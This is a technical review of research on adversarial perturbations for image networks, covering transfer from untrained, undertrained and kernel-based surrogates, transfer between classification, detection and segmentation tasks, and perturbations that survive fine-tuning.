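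*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial random weights. It used two as surrogates and 100 as targets, with identical attack settings, so any difference between the two surrogates' results came from their initial weights. An untrained surrogate depends even more on its random weights, which is a reason to test many initialisations, since a single pattern could do well or badly by luck.

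The architectures should include a network without pooling, because pooling gives random convolutional networks their preferred directions, and a transformer, as both surrogate and target. A PSP-UAP pattern from the trained ConvNeXt-B changed 86.6% of labels on ConvNeXt-B itself and an average of 59.5% on five older convolutional networks, but only 13.9% on DeiT3. If convolution causes this gap, a pattern from an untrained convolutional network should show a similar one.

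The test might well give a low fooling rate. Pooling preserves broad patterns best, so maximising activations in a random network may produce a very coarse pattern, and ordinary trained networks are robust to perturbations at the lowest frequencies. A low rate on ordinary targets would then show only that the patterns that most activate the untrained network are not the ones that fool those targets.

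### Two networks after one training step

The experiments closest to using an untrained surrogate used networks that had taken a few training steps. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) started two networks from independent random weights and trained them in parallel. After every step, it computed an adversarial perturbation on each network for the same 100 test images and measured the angle between the two perturbations. The networks saw the training images in different orders, so they learned from different images in the early steps.

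In the main example, two deep fully connected networks learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Training used Adam, a common method for adjusting weights, with 128 images per step and a learning rate of 0.01. Before training, the angle was close to 90°, as the theory of random networks predicts. After one step it was below 40°, although both networks still had 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth.

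An angle of 40° is far smaller than chance would produce. BenShmuel drew 100,000 pairs of random vectors in the 3,072 dimensions of these images, and the smallest angle within a pair was 85.3°.

He also found the effect in convolutional networks, including one with seven convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-11 trained to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet with 16 images per step. He reports it for eight more pairs of networks trained on cats and dogs, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and between 16 and 1,024 images per step. Some pairs combined different designs, such as a shallow and a deep fully connected network, or two different convolutional networks. No pair combined a fully connected network with a convolutional one, so these experiments don't show whether early alignment occurs between the two types.

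The angles near 90° at the start are evidence against a purely architectural explanation, because two networks with the same architecture had almost no common adversarial direction before training. But the angle is too coarse a measure to rule out a weaker architectural preference. For example, if an architecture concentrated 90% of its squared gradient in 100 of 3,072 directions, two random networks would have gradients about 85° apart, which is hard to distinguish from 90° on a graph.

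### What the angles leave out

BenShmuel folded his angles, recording any angle a above 90° as 180° − a. Unrelated directions still average about 89° after folding, so folding cannot explain a drop to 40°. But it hides whether two perturbations point in similar or opposite directions. If the perturbation that harms one network is the exact opposite of the one that harms the other, the true angle is 180° but the recorded angle is 0°. With two classes, an attacker who used the first network's perturbation on the second would make the second network more confident in the correct label.

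He says that the correlation was sometimes negative but does not say how often. A small folded angle therefore shows that both networks are sensitive to the same pattern, but not that a perturbation from one would fool the other. He did not measure fooling rates.

The study also differs from the missing test because it used perturbations for individual images, and the network it attacked was at the same early stage of training as the one used to make them. It is still unknown whether a pattern from a network after one training step would fool a fully trained network.

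### Why the networks align

BenShmuel traces the alignment to the first layer, where a training step changes every unit's weight vector. He trained pairs of networks for one step on different batches of 30 images and measured the angles between the changes. The average angle between changes in different networks was 73.7° to 75.9°, depending on the architectures. His formula for the typical angle between random vectors in n dimensions is arccos(1/√n), which gives about 89° for the weight vectors' 3,072 dimensions and 75.5° for 16 dimensions. The changes therefore look roughly like random vectors in a 16-dimensional space.

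He does not explain why the changes are so similar, but the chain rule suggests a reason. Write x_b for image b in the batch, θⱼ for the weights of unit j, and δⱼ(b) for how strongly the loss on image b depends on the input to unit j. Then

change in θⱼ ∝ −Σ_b δⱼ(b) x_b

Training changes each unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, and photographs differ from one another mostly in broad areas of light, dark and colour. Weighted sums of different photographs therefore tend to point in a small number of common directions.

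The gradient with respect to the input image is a weighted sum of the first layer's weights, as in the network of Bubeck and colleagues. If the training step is large compared with the random starting weights, this gradient is also mostly a sum of photographs. BenShmuel checked this by taking one step so large that the starting weights hardly mattered. The average angle between a unit's weights and the network's adversarial perturbations fell to between 66° and 73°. Adding many weight vectors can strengthen what they share and cancel the rest, which may be why whole perturbations are closer together than individual weight vectors.

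The step size explains the role of the optimiser. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, and the gradient for each weight is usually far below 1. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step, after corrections for the short history, this is

θ − lr × g / √(g² + ε) ≈ θ − lr × sign(g)

where g is the gradient, lr the learning rate and ε a tiny constant. Adam thus moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate. In a network scaled like the one that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, the weights start at a size of about 0.018. One Adam step with a learning rate of 0.01 would change them by more than half of that, and one with a learning rate of 0.0001 by about half a percent. BenShmuel found that early alignment also occurs with plain gradient descent, but it is weaker and needs a high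 learning rate.

The learning rate had a lasting effect as well. He trained pairs of convolutional networks on aeroplanes and cars until they converged, using a rate of 0.01 for some pairs and 0.0001 for others. Accuracy ended up about the same at both rates, but the angles between the paired networks' perturbations were very different. He suggests that early alignment steers both networks towards similar solutions. That is possible, but the learning rate also changes many other things about training, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of early alignment.

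### What one step can teach a network

After one step, both networks have learned something from data, so their alignment does not come from architecture alone. The labels affect the signs of the weights δⱼ(b), so the step moves the network towards whatever distinguishes the cats from the dogs in that batch. With 128 images, much of that difference is chance, such as a few dogs on bright lawns. The networks have most likely both learned crude statistics of photographs, such as broad brightness and colour, which would be the same for lorries and frogs, rather than much about cats and dogs. This is an inference from the mechanism, because BenShmuel did not examine what the aligned perturbations look like.

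A network with 50% accuracy at telling cats from dogs may still have learned something about the two classes. For example, it may give dogs slightly higher scores than cats, but if all its scores are above the threshold for "dog", it will label every image "dog" and be right half the time. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold would be a better check of whether the network has learned anything.

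BenShmuel also claims that early transferability could occur with data that is impossible to learn, such as random-noise images. None of the experiments he lists uses such data, and the mechanism suggests that whether it occurs would depend on the noise. If each pixel is random with an average of zero, two networks that see different images would receive unrelated sums of noise, so their first-layer changes should be nearly orthogonal. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all the images share a flat grey component, and the first-layer changes could align along it.

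The argument from photographs also applies to universality. If a training step pushes most first-layer weights towards a few common directions, the gradients for different images should resemble each other, and one pattern should work on many images. BenShmuel only compared two networks on the same image. Comparing one network's gradients across different images would take little extra work and would connect early alignment to universal perturbations.

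### Surrogates built from the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel K allows a longer training run without any feature learning, because in an infinitely wide network it stays fixed throughout training. An attacker who knows the architecture, the training images and their labels can calculate the trained network's output without training it. If X is the set of training images, Y their labels (+1 or −1), η the learning rate and t the training time, the average output over random starting weights is

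f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(X, X)t)) Y

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this formula as a surrogate. For an image x with label y, their attack moves every pixel by the budget ε in the direction that lowers the score of the correct label:

x̃ = x − y ε sign(∇ₓ f_t(x))

The team tested it on real networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. The networks learned either to classify the ten MNIST digits or to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Small learning rates kept them close to lazy training. For each dataset, the team trained three networks from different random weights. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1.

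The kernel's perturbations lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations computed on the networks themselves. By the end of training, both kinds reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The gradients of the kernel and the networks were closely aligned throughout. Networks with different starting weights also had very similar gradients to each other.

That last result seems to contradict the conclusion that lazily trained networks keep nearly orthogonal gradients. Two differences in setup probably explain this. Tsilivis and Kempe started from small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the random part of each gradient was small. When measuring a network, they also subtracted the output it gave before training, which removes much of the remaining random part. They were therefore comparing mainly the part of the function that training had added, which is nearly the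 same for every random start.

So two networks can have common adversarial directions without learning any features, provided that they learn from the same data with the same architecture. For a network of this kind, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/2 − φ/2π) × (x · x′)

where φ is the angle between x and x′. Taking the gradient of the trained output gives a weighted sum of the training images plus a multiple of x itself. As after a single step, the adversarial directions are made of training images. At the start of training, when t is small, the formula for the output reduces to ηt Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The network compares the new image with every training image and adds the results for one class and subtracts those for the other.

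The formula also gives the order of learning. The eigenvectors of K(X, X) divide the output into separate parts, which Tsilivis and Kempe call features, and the parts with the largest eigenvalues are fitted first. Using one image of a car, they plotted the first five features for seven architectures, fully connected and convolutional, and found them fairly similar. The fourth seemed to represent the image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. This is the best available support for the idea that early training mostly captures crude statistics, though it comes from kernels rather than ordinary networks.

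If that is right, architecture affects what networks learn first less than it affects what random networks respond to. However, Tsilivis and Kempe found that these early features tend to be robust, while many of the later ones are non-robust. A pattern that exploited only the crude early features might need a large perturbation budget to change many labels.

The kernel attack has been tested only on networks that matched the kernel's architecture and trained lazily, and only with perturbations made for individual images. Tsilivis and Kempe think the kernel might explain transfer between fully connected networks of different depths, because the formula for each depth builds on the formula for the depth below. They did not test this, and they call for a study across architectures. They also found that the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network changed substantially during training, especially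 early on, so a kernel fixed in advance would describe such a network poorly.

### Stopping training early

A partly trained surrogate can work better than a fully trained one. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained networks of five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved a copy after each epoch. When they attacked one ResNet-18 with perturbations from another, copies from epochs 20 to 40 were the best surrogates at nearly every stage of the target's training.

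They then attacked fully trained networks with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the targets' accuracy, in percent, after two attacks from a ResNet-18 surrogate. The targets were about 94% to 96% accurate on clean images, and guessing would give 10%. The basic attack takes 20 small steps that raise the surrogate's loss, and the momentum attack also averages over earlier steps.

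| Target | Basic attack, undertrained surrogate | Basic attack, fully trained surrogate | Momentum attack, undertrained surrogate | Momentum attack, fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2 | 22.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| SENet-18 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| MobileNet v2 | 2.8 | 22.4 | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6 | 35.4 | 5.6 | 26.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.1 | 21.6 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

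The gain was usually smaller on ImageNet. With the momentum attack, an undertrained ResNet-18 reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 12.6%, compared with 15.1% for a fully trained ResNet-18. The difference was larger when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate and ResNet-18 the target, with accuracy falling to 5.3% for the undertrained surrogate and 17.1% for the fully trained one. Stopping training early gave almost no gain for MobileNet v2.

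Miller and Vosoughi's explanation is based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. On a sharply curved loss surface, an attack can get stuck at a local peak that exists only in the surrogate, and its perturbation then won't transfer. Curvature had a local minimum at the best epoch for transfer for every architecture except MobileNet v2. Momentum helps an attack escape local peaks, so it should help most where curvature is high. The benefit from momentum did correlate with curvature, at 0.86 on average.

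Transfer was also related to the gradient similarity between surrogate and target, which rose sharply after epoch 30 as transfer improved, but in many cases did not fall when transfer later got worse. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy after the attack.

These surrogates are far from untrained. By epoch 20, a network has trained on 50,000 photographs twenty times. The earliest copies were worse surrogates than those from epochs 20 to 40, so training must add something that helps transfer, which a bias present before training would not explain. The benefit of stopping early also seems distinct from BenShmuel's early alignment, because Adam strengthens early alignment, whereas Miller and Vosoughi found that undertrained surrogates had a much smaller advantage with Adam.

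Other researchers had proposed that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, and that robust features transfer better. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this with the CIFAR-10 datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. If the proposal were right, transfer should fall during training for a surrogate trained on robust features and rise for one trained on non-robust features. Transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 of 150 and then fell. A surrogate trained on the original images also transferred best at the same epoch whether the target was trained on robust or non-robust features.

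This only seems to conflict with the order of learning that Tsilivis and Kempe found in kernels, since networks may well learn crude robust features first, in the earliest steps, long before the epochs at which transfer peaks.

The peaks followed the learning rate, which was cut to a tenth of its value at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, transfer was best between epochs 51 and 55. When Gubri and colleagues moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. The sharpness of the loss, or how much it rises when the weights change slightly, also fell when the learning rate was cut. Sharpness here is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas Miller and Vosoughi measured curvature with respect to the image. Training methods that keep sharpness low throughout gave better surrogates than early stopping, by up to 28.8 percentage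 points.

Gubri and colleagues treat transfer as a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, and conclude that late training makes representations too specific. But networks with different internal representations can respond to inputs in the same way, so the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the same architecture, trained on the same images, can be a much better or worse surrogate depending on the learning rate and when training stops. An experiment comparing untrained with trained surrogates would need to include several training stages, because a single fully trained surrogate could make training look less useful for transfer than it is.

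## Perturbations that carry over to another task

A classifier gives a whole photograph one label, an object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel. Perturbations computed on one of these kinds of network often harm the others too. Engineers usually build detectors and segmentation networks out of trained classifiers, so the networks may share learned features despite their different jobs. This weakens the case that the perturbations carry over because of low-level sensitivity or an effect of architecture.

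Three claims about tasks are easy to confuse:

- One objective works on networks for several tasks. The attacker uses the same loss each time but computes a new perturbation on each network.
- One perturbation works on several tasks. The attacker computes it on a network for one task and adds it to the input of a network for another.
- One perturbation survives fine-tuning, in which someone takes a trained network and trains it further on new data. The attacker has only the original network.

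### The same objective on different tasks

Mopuri and colleagues applied GD-UAP, which maximises a network's activations, to four segmentation networks and to two networks that estimate the distance of each point in a photograph. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, this divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together. The score is the average over categories, expressed as a percentage.

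Made with a budget of 10 and random Gaussian images in place of photographs, the patterns lowered mIoU from 46.2 to 10.4 on a network based on AlexNet, and from 74.9 to 58.7 on one based on ResNet-101. Random noise lowered it by at most 1.5 points. On a network based on ResNet-50 that estimates distance, the share of pixels estimated to within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance fell from 82.9% to 46.0%. Giving every pixel the average distance in the training set would put 63.8% of pixels within that range.

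The size of the damage depends on how it is measured. A pattern made with 10,000 of the distance network's training photographs instead of random images disturbed fewer pixels, but much more severely. It left 70.8% of pixels within the factor of 1.25, but raised the squared error to nearly nine times its normal value.

These results support only the claim that the objective carries over to other tasks. Mopuri and colleagues computed each perturbation for segmentation and distance estimation on the same network they attacked with it, so they did not transfer any perturbation from one task to another. The objective carries over because it needs only activations, which all these networks have.

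### Between detection and segmentation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did move perturbations between tasks. Their attack computes a new perturbation for every image, so these are not universal perturbations. It treats each pixel (in a segmentation network) or each candidate box (in a detector) as a separate thing to misclassify. For each such item t with the correct category l, it picks a random wrong category l′ and then lowers

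Loss = Σ_t [ f_l(x, t) − f_l′(x, t) ]

where f_c(x, t) is the network's score for category c. Each step counts only the items that the network still gets right, and it changes no pixel value by more than 0.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. The attack stops when no correct items remain, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Xie and colleagues saw the clearest transfer between tasks when both networks used VGG-16. Perturbations from a VGG segmentation network lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, from 68.9 to 56.3. Perturbations from the detector lowered the segmentation network's mIoU from 54.9 to 43.1.

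The effect was much smaller between different architectures. Perturbations from the same segmentation network lowered the mAP of a detector based on ZFNet, an older convolutional network, only from 56.8 to 55.2. Perturbations from the ZFNet detector reduced the VGG detector's mAP only from 69.1 to 66.0, even though both networks perform the same task. A common architecture therefore mattered more than a common task, and Xie and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are closely related to architecture.

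The perturbations were also very small, which may partly explain the weak transfer between architectures. The attack sets no fixed limit on their size, and the average change was less than one unit on the scale of 0 to 255, whereas later cross-task attacks allowed changes of up to 16. Adding together the perturbations from four networks lowered the mAP of a ResNet-101 detector from 80.2 to 64.5, while the best single perturbation lowered it to 73.9. That test used only 110 images.

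Shared pretrained weights could also explain the strong VGG results. The standard way to build both this kind of segmentation network and Faster R-CNN is to fine-tune VGG-16 weights trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If Xie and colleagues built their networks this way, the networks had the same starting weights as well as the same architecture.

The same study also paired a ZFNet detector with an AlexNet segmentation network. ZFNet is a modified AlexNet, so the two have similar designs, but their weights were trained separately. Perturbations from the ZFNet detector lowered the AlexNet network's mIoU by 4.0 points, and those from the AlexNet network lowered the detector's mAP by 1.2 points. For the VGG pair, the drop was about 12 points in each direction. This is only one comparison, and ZFNet and AlexNet differ most in their first layers, but it suggests that shared weights accounted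 for much of the transfer between the VGG networks.

### A universal pattern from segmentation to detection

In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested a universal perturbation across tasks. They had noticed that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks are coarser than those computed on ordinary networks, with neighbouring pixels changing together, so they built a small module that turns an ordinary network's gradient into such a pattern.

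The module divides the image into regions, by default one for each column of pixels. It normalises the gradient within each region, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. It has only 12 learned numbers plus two per region. After training on 5,000 images, it is too simple to adapt to each image, and its output hardly depends on the input. Li and colleagues then feed it a blank input and use

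v = ε × sign(T(0))

where T is the module and ε the budget. With a blank input, the output is the same at every point in a column, so the result is a set of vertical stripes.

The cross-task test used a segmentation network based on Xception-65 as the surrogate and a Faster R-CNN based on VGG-16 as the target. The paper's default perturbation budget is 16. The universal perturbation lowered the detector's mAP from 69.2 to 31.6. Three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image lowered it less, to 43.1, 41.6 and 36.2. The surrogate and target had different backbones, so shared weights cannot explain this result.

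Simple stripes might account for some of the detector's 37.6-point drop. In a separate test on an adversarially trained classifier, Li and colleagues gave each region a random sign instead of a learned one. The random pattern raised the error rate by 14.0 points and the learned one by 24.6, so more than half of the effect did not require a surrogate. They did not try random stripes on the detector, so it is unclear how much of its drop depended on the segmentation network.

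Li and colleagues found that the wrong labels classifiers gave most often for a grid pattern were "quilt", "shower curtain" and "container ship", all categories whose photographs often contain grids. They suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that their perturbations attack the low-level part of a network, which is why they tried the detector.

### From classifiers to detectors

In an early test, perturbations made to fool classifiers had no visible effect on the output of three detection and segmentation models. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, used three standard attacks on ImageNet classifiers to make a separate perturbation for each image. They fed the altered images to two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and to Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object. All three models had ResNet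 backbones, and the classifiers included ResNets.

They argue that this happens because a detector in effect crops each object and classifies it at a new resolution, and their perturbations did not survive such changes. A classifier labelled one altered photograph of a dog "tennis ball" with 75.7% confidence. Cropping one line of pixels from one side reduced the confidence to 50.3%, and cropping two more lines from an adjacent side changed the label to "golden retriever". Enlarging the image or rotating it by one degree also undid the attack.

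Perturbations this fragile could well fail on a detector that resizes its input. The cropping argument is less convincing, because Faster R-CNN processes the whole image once and crops the resulting activations, not the pixels, and RetinaNet does not crop at all. The attacks also failed between classifiers. The image that made ResNet-50 output "tennis ball" did not fool VGG-16. The failure on detectors is therefore little evidence that the change of task was the cause. Gurbaxani and Mishra show example images but report no detection scores. They give a limit of 0.3 for two of the attacks without stating the scale, and on a scale of 0 to 255 that would be tiny.

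Within about a year, stronger attacks gave different results. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, computed perturbations for individual images on ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 16. Their attack changes the image to reduce the standard deviation of the activations in one chosen layer, which lowers the "contrast" inside the network. In the extreme case, every activation has the same value and the later layers receive no information about what is in the image.

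A simplified calculation shows why this should work on any task. Let a be the activations, and let an output such as the score of the correct category be y = w · a, with w a list of weights. A small step of size α that lowers the standard deviation of a changes the output by

Δy = −α × Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

where Cov is the covariance over the entries of the two lists. (The published formula has a different constant factor, which does not affect the sign.) An output is usually high because its weights line up with the activations, which makes the covariance positive, so the step lowers the output. Nothing in the argument requires y to be the score of a category. The calculation doesn't prove that the final answer changes, though, because the scores of wrong answers can fall as well.

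Lu and colleagues compared their method, dispersion reduction, with attacks that raise the classifier's own loss. One such attack, run for 100 steps on VGG-16, reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN based on ResNet-50 to 4.9 on COCO and 6.4 on Pascal VOC, two standard collections of photographs with labelled objects. With 20 smaller steps, the scores were 9.7 and 14.2. YOLOv3, a detector with its own backbone, was harder to fool and kept scores of 21.6 and 38.7 even after the 100-step attack. An ordinary classifier attack can thus ruin a detector with a different backbone if it is strong enough. Dispersion reduction left mAP 52% lower and mIoU 31% lower than the best competing attack did.

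Dispersion reduction worked best on the middle layers of VGG-16. Lu and colleagues reason that the perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change activations in the early layers, while activations near the output already vary little. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, names a layer in VGG-16's third block and one in the conv3 stage of ResNet-152 as good choices.

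Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, also attacked middle layers. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, to maximise

‖f(x) − f(x + v)‖²

where f gives the activations of one middle layer of a trained classifier, x is the image and v is the perturbation. Their targets were four versions of SSD, a detector that finds and names objects in a single pass, each with a different backbone.

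At a budget of 16, generators trained on ImageNet photographs reduced the average mAP from 62.7 to 9.3. Two earlier generator methods, which attack the classifier's output instead of a middle layer, reduced it to 14.5 and 14.4. When the new method's generators were trained on comic book images instead, they reduced it to 10.0, so the content of the training images hardly mattered, although the classifiers that supplied the activations were still trained on ImageNet.

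Nakka and Salzmann argue that middle layers in different networks respond to similar textures, whereas the last layers are specific to the task. They found that the early layers respond to stripes and edges and took a larger budget to attack. Their perturbations contain repeating patterns that match what the most disturbed filters respond to. Much of each perturbation may therefore be the same from image to image, but the two did not test whether one image's perturbation works on another.

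The table lists the main cross-task tests that report a score before and after the attack. The scores are mAP unless marked.

| Source of the perturbation | Target | Type | Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 segmentation network (Xie and colleagues) | VGG-16 detector | Per image | None fixed, average below 1 | 68.9 | 56.3 |
| VGG-16 detector (Xie and colleagues) | VGG-16 segmentation network | Per image | None fixed, average below 1 | 54.9 (mIoU) | 43.1 (mIoU) |
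| VGG-16 segmentation network (Xie and colleagues) | ResNet-101 detector | Per image | None fixed, average below 1 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| Xception-65 segmentation network (Li and colleagues) | VGG-16 detector | Universal | 16 (default) | 69.2 | 31.6 |
| VGG-16 classifier (Nakka and Salzmann) | VGG-16 detector | Per image | 16 | 68.1 | 8.3 |
| DenseNet-121 classifier (Nakka and Salzmann) | VGG-16 detector | Per image | 16 | 68.1 | 4.7 |
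| Five classifiers, average (Nakka and Salzmann) | Four detectors, average | Per image | 16 | 62.7 | 9.3 |

Only one of these perturbations is universal.

### Shared weights or shared photographs

If a detector was initialized with an ImageNet classifier's weights, a perturbation made for that classifier may disturb the same learned filters in both networks. Its success on the detector would then show that the detector kept those filters, not that architecture explains the transfer. Nakka and Salzmann's results allow a rough test of this. If shared weights were essential, a generator trained against VGG-16 should do far more damage to the VGG-16 detector than to the other detectors.

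The difference is small. The VGG-16 generator left the VGG-16 detector with 12% of its original mAP and the other three with 16% to 19%. The generator trained against DenseNet-121 left the VGG-16 detector with only 7%, so it did better than the generator with the matching backbone. Li and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also found large drops across different backbones. Shared weights may explain the VGG results of Xie and colleagues, but stronger attacks evidently don't need them.

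Networks that share no weights may still have been trained on the same images. All the surrogate classifiers that Nakka and Salzmann used in these tests were trained on ImageNet, and a detector's backbone is normally pretrained on it too. Two such networks could separately learn similar texture filters, which would be shared features even though the weights differ.

Nakka and Salzmann tried a more distant task, using a surrogate trained to recognise disease in chest X-rays. At a budget of 10, perturbations from generators trained against it changed an average of 68.5% of labels on five ImageNet classifiers. The same objection applies, because the published recipe for the X-ray network starts from a DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet. Its filters for edges and textures may come largely from photographs, so the result may not show transfer between networks trained on entirely different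 images.

None of these studies compares a detector that started from ImageNet weights with one of the same design that started from random weights. That experiment is feasible, because detectors can learn from random weights if they train for longer. If both were equally vulnerable to a perturbation from an ImageNet classifier, inherited weights could not be the reason. But the detector trained from scratch would still have learned from photographs, as the classifier had. To remove that similarity too, the target would have to learn from random weights on images unlike photographs, such as X-rays.

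### What survives fine-tuning

When the target is fine-tuned from the surrogate, the two are certain to share weights. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether an attacker who downloads a public network can make one universal perturbation that works on versions other people fine-tune from it, without knowing what data they use or for what purpose.

They first measured how far the weights in each layer move during fine-tuning, and found that the early layers change least. Their attack therefore maximises the activations of the first layer, averaged over ImageNet images x:

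maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + v)‖², subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 0.05

Here f₁ gives the first layer's activations, and the budget of 0.05 is about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two additions make the attack stronger. One includes the second layer in the sum, and the other also maximises the response to random-noise images. The noise varies in brightness and contrast because fine-tuning datasets differ from ImageNet in both. The varied noise raised the average success rate over three networks by 4.4 points, while noise with ImageNet's own brightness and contrast gave almost no gain.

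Ban and Dong tested two ResNets and a vision transformer, all pre-trained without labels. They fine-tuned each network on ten classification datasets, including cars, pets, birds, textures and house numbers. The table gives the error rate after the attack, in percent, averaged over the ten datasets. These rates include images that the network misclassifies even without the attack, so they are not fooling rates.

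| Pre-trained network | First-layer attack with varied noise | Fast Feature Fool (best of three versions) | Original universal perturbation | Stronger universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 72.2 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 95.3 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

The error varied widely across datasets and models. On the fine-tuned ResNet-101, it was 94.2% for cars but only 11.4% for house numbers and 14.6% for CIFAR-10. On the ResNet-50, the same method reached 95.3% for house numbers. Sharing the first layer's weights therefore does not guarantee success. Dispersion reduction, which Ban and Dong included for comparison, did poorly, with average errors between 27.0% and 48.3%.

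Patterns that did best on the original data did not do best after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the original universal perturbation reached 88.1% on ResNet-101, and the basic first-layer attack only 37.4%. On the ten new datasets, the original perturbation reached 43.9% and the first-layer attack 67.0%. The original perturbation pushes images across decision boundaries that fine-tuning replaces.

Ban and Dong explain the reversal by comparing the changes each attack would make to the pattern for different images. The average cosine similarity between the changes for two successive images was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the original algorithm, so the original algorithm's changes were almost unrelated from one image to the next. An attack that makes similar changes for different ImageNet photographs would probably also make similar changes for photographs of cars or birds.

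Longer fine-tuning can leave the target more vulnerable. On STL-10, a ten-category photograph dataset, a network fine-tuned for five passes through the data classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of attacked ones correctly. After nineteen passes, its accuracy had risen by 1.6 points on clean images but fallen to 29.0% on attacked ones. If fine-tuning gradually erased what the surrogate and target have in common, accuracy under attack should have risen.

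These experiments support the claim that a perturbation can survive fine-tuning, and they show that an attacker can achieve this through the elementary filters of the first layer. They don't show that learned features are unnecessary, because the target inherits those filters from the surrogate. They also don't test transfer from classification to another kind of output, since all ten datasets are for classification. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture, researchers could compute the perturbation on one pre-trained network and test it on versions fine-tuned from a second network of the same design that was trained independently.

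The problem is worst for systems that use a pre-trained encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers, without changing its weights. If several systems for captioning, search or segmentation use the same frozen encoder, a perturbation that scrambles its output can damage all of them. This would matter for security, but it would still be one attack on one network, even if many tasks depend on it.

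## Comparisons that vary architecture, data and layer

Two networks that are vulnerable to the same perturbation usually have several things in common, such as convolution, training photographs, output categories and similar early filters. Several teams have tried to find out which of these matters by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

### Splitting a perturbation into three parts

In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, Horace He and colleagues treat a perturbation as the sum of three parts. One depends on the random starting weights of a particular network, one on its architecture and one on the data. They call the part that comes from the starting weights noise. For a given image, the method works as follows:

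1. Train several copies of one architecture from different random weights, and compute a perturbation v on the first copy.
2. Average the outputs of the other copies, and compute a perturbation u on that average. Quirks of single copies mostly cancel, so u should contain little noise.
3. Subtract from v its component along u. The remainder is the noise part.
4. Compute perturbations on other architectures, again using several copies of each, and average them to get the data part d.
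5. Subtract from u its component along d. The remainder is the architecture part.

As formulas:

noise part = v − (v·u / u·u) u

architecture part = u − (u·d / d·d) d

The team tested the method on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of about 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. On ResNet18, the ordinary perturbation v changed 68.3% of labels on the copy it came from and 46.7% on five copies not used to compute it. The noise part changed 60.2% on the first copy but only 20.3% on the five new ones. The perturbation u changed 59.5% on the five new copies.

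The noise part was also about 3.4 times as long as the component along u. Most of an ordinary single-image perturbation is therefore specific to one trained copy, and only a small component transfers well.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to universal perturbations in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They shift the surrogate's weights slightly at every step, so that the pattern has to work on many nearby versions of the network. With 10,000 training images, this raised the average white-box fooling rate on five convolutional networks by only one point over the best earlier method, to 95.9%, but with 500 images the gain was 12.1 points. They also report better transfer.

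To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, Horace He's team used four architectures. For each source architecture, they computed u on four copies of it and d on twelve networks, four of each of the other architectures. The table gives fooling rates, in percent, on copies that the team had not used to compute the perturbations. The first number in each cell is for the source architecture and the second is for the other three.

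| Source architecture | u (noise mostly removed) | Data part | Architecture part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.4 / 50.7 | 54.8 / 60.8 | 36.9 / 30.3 |
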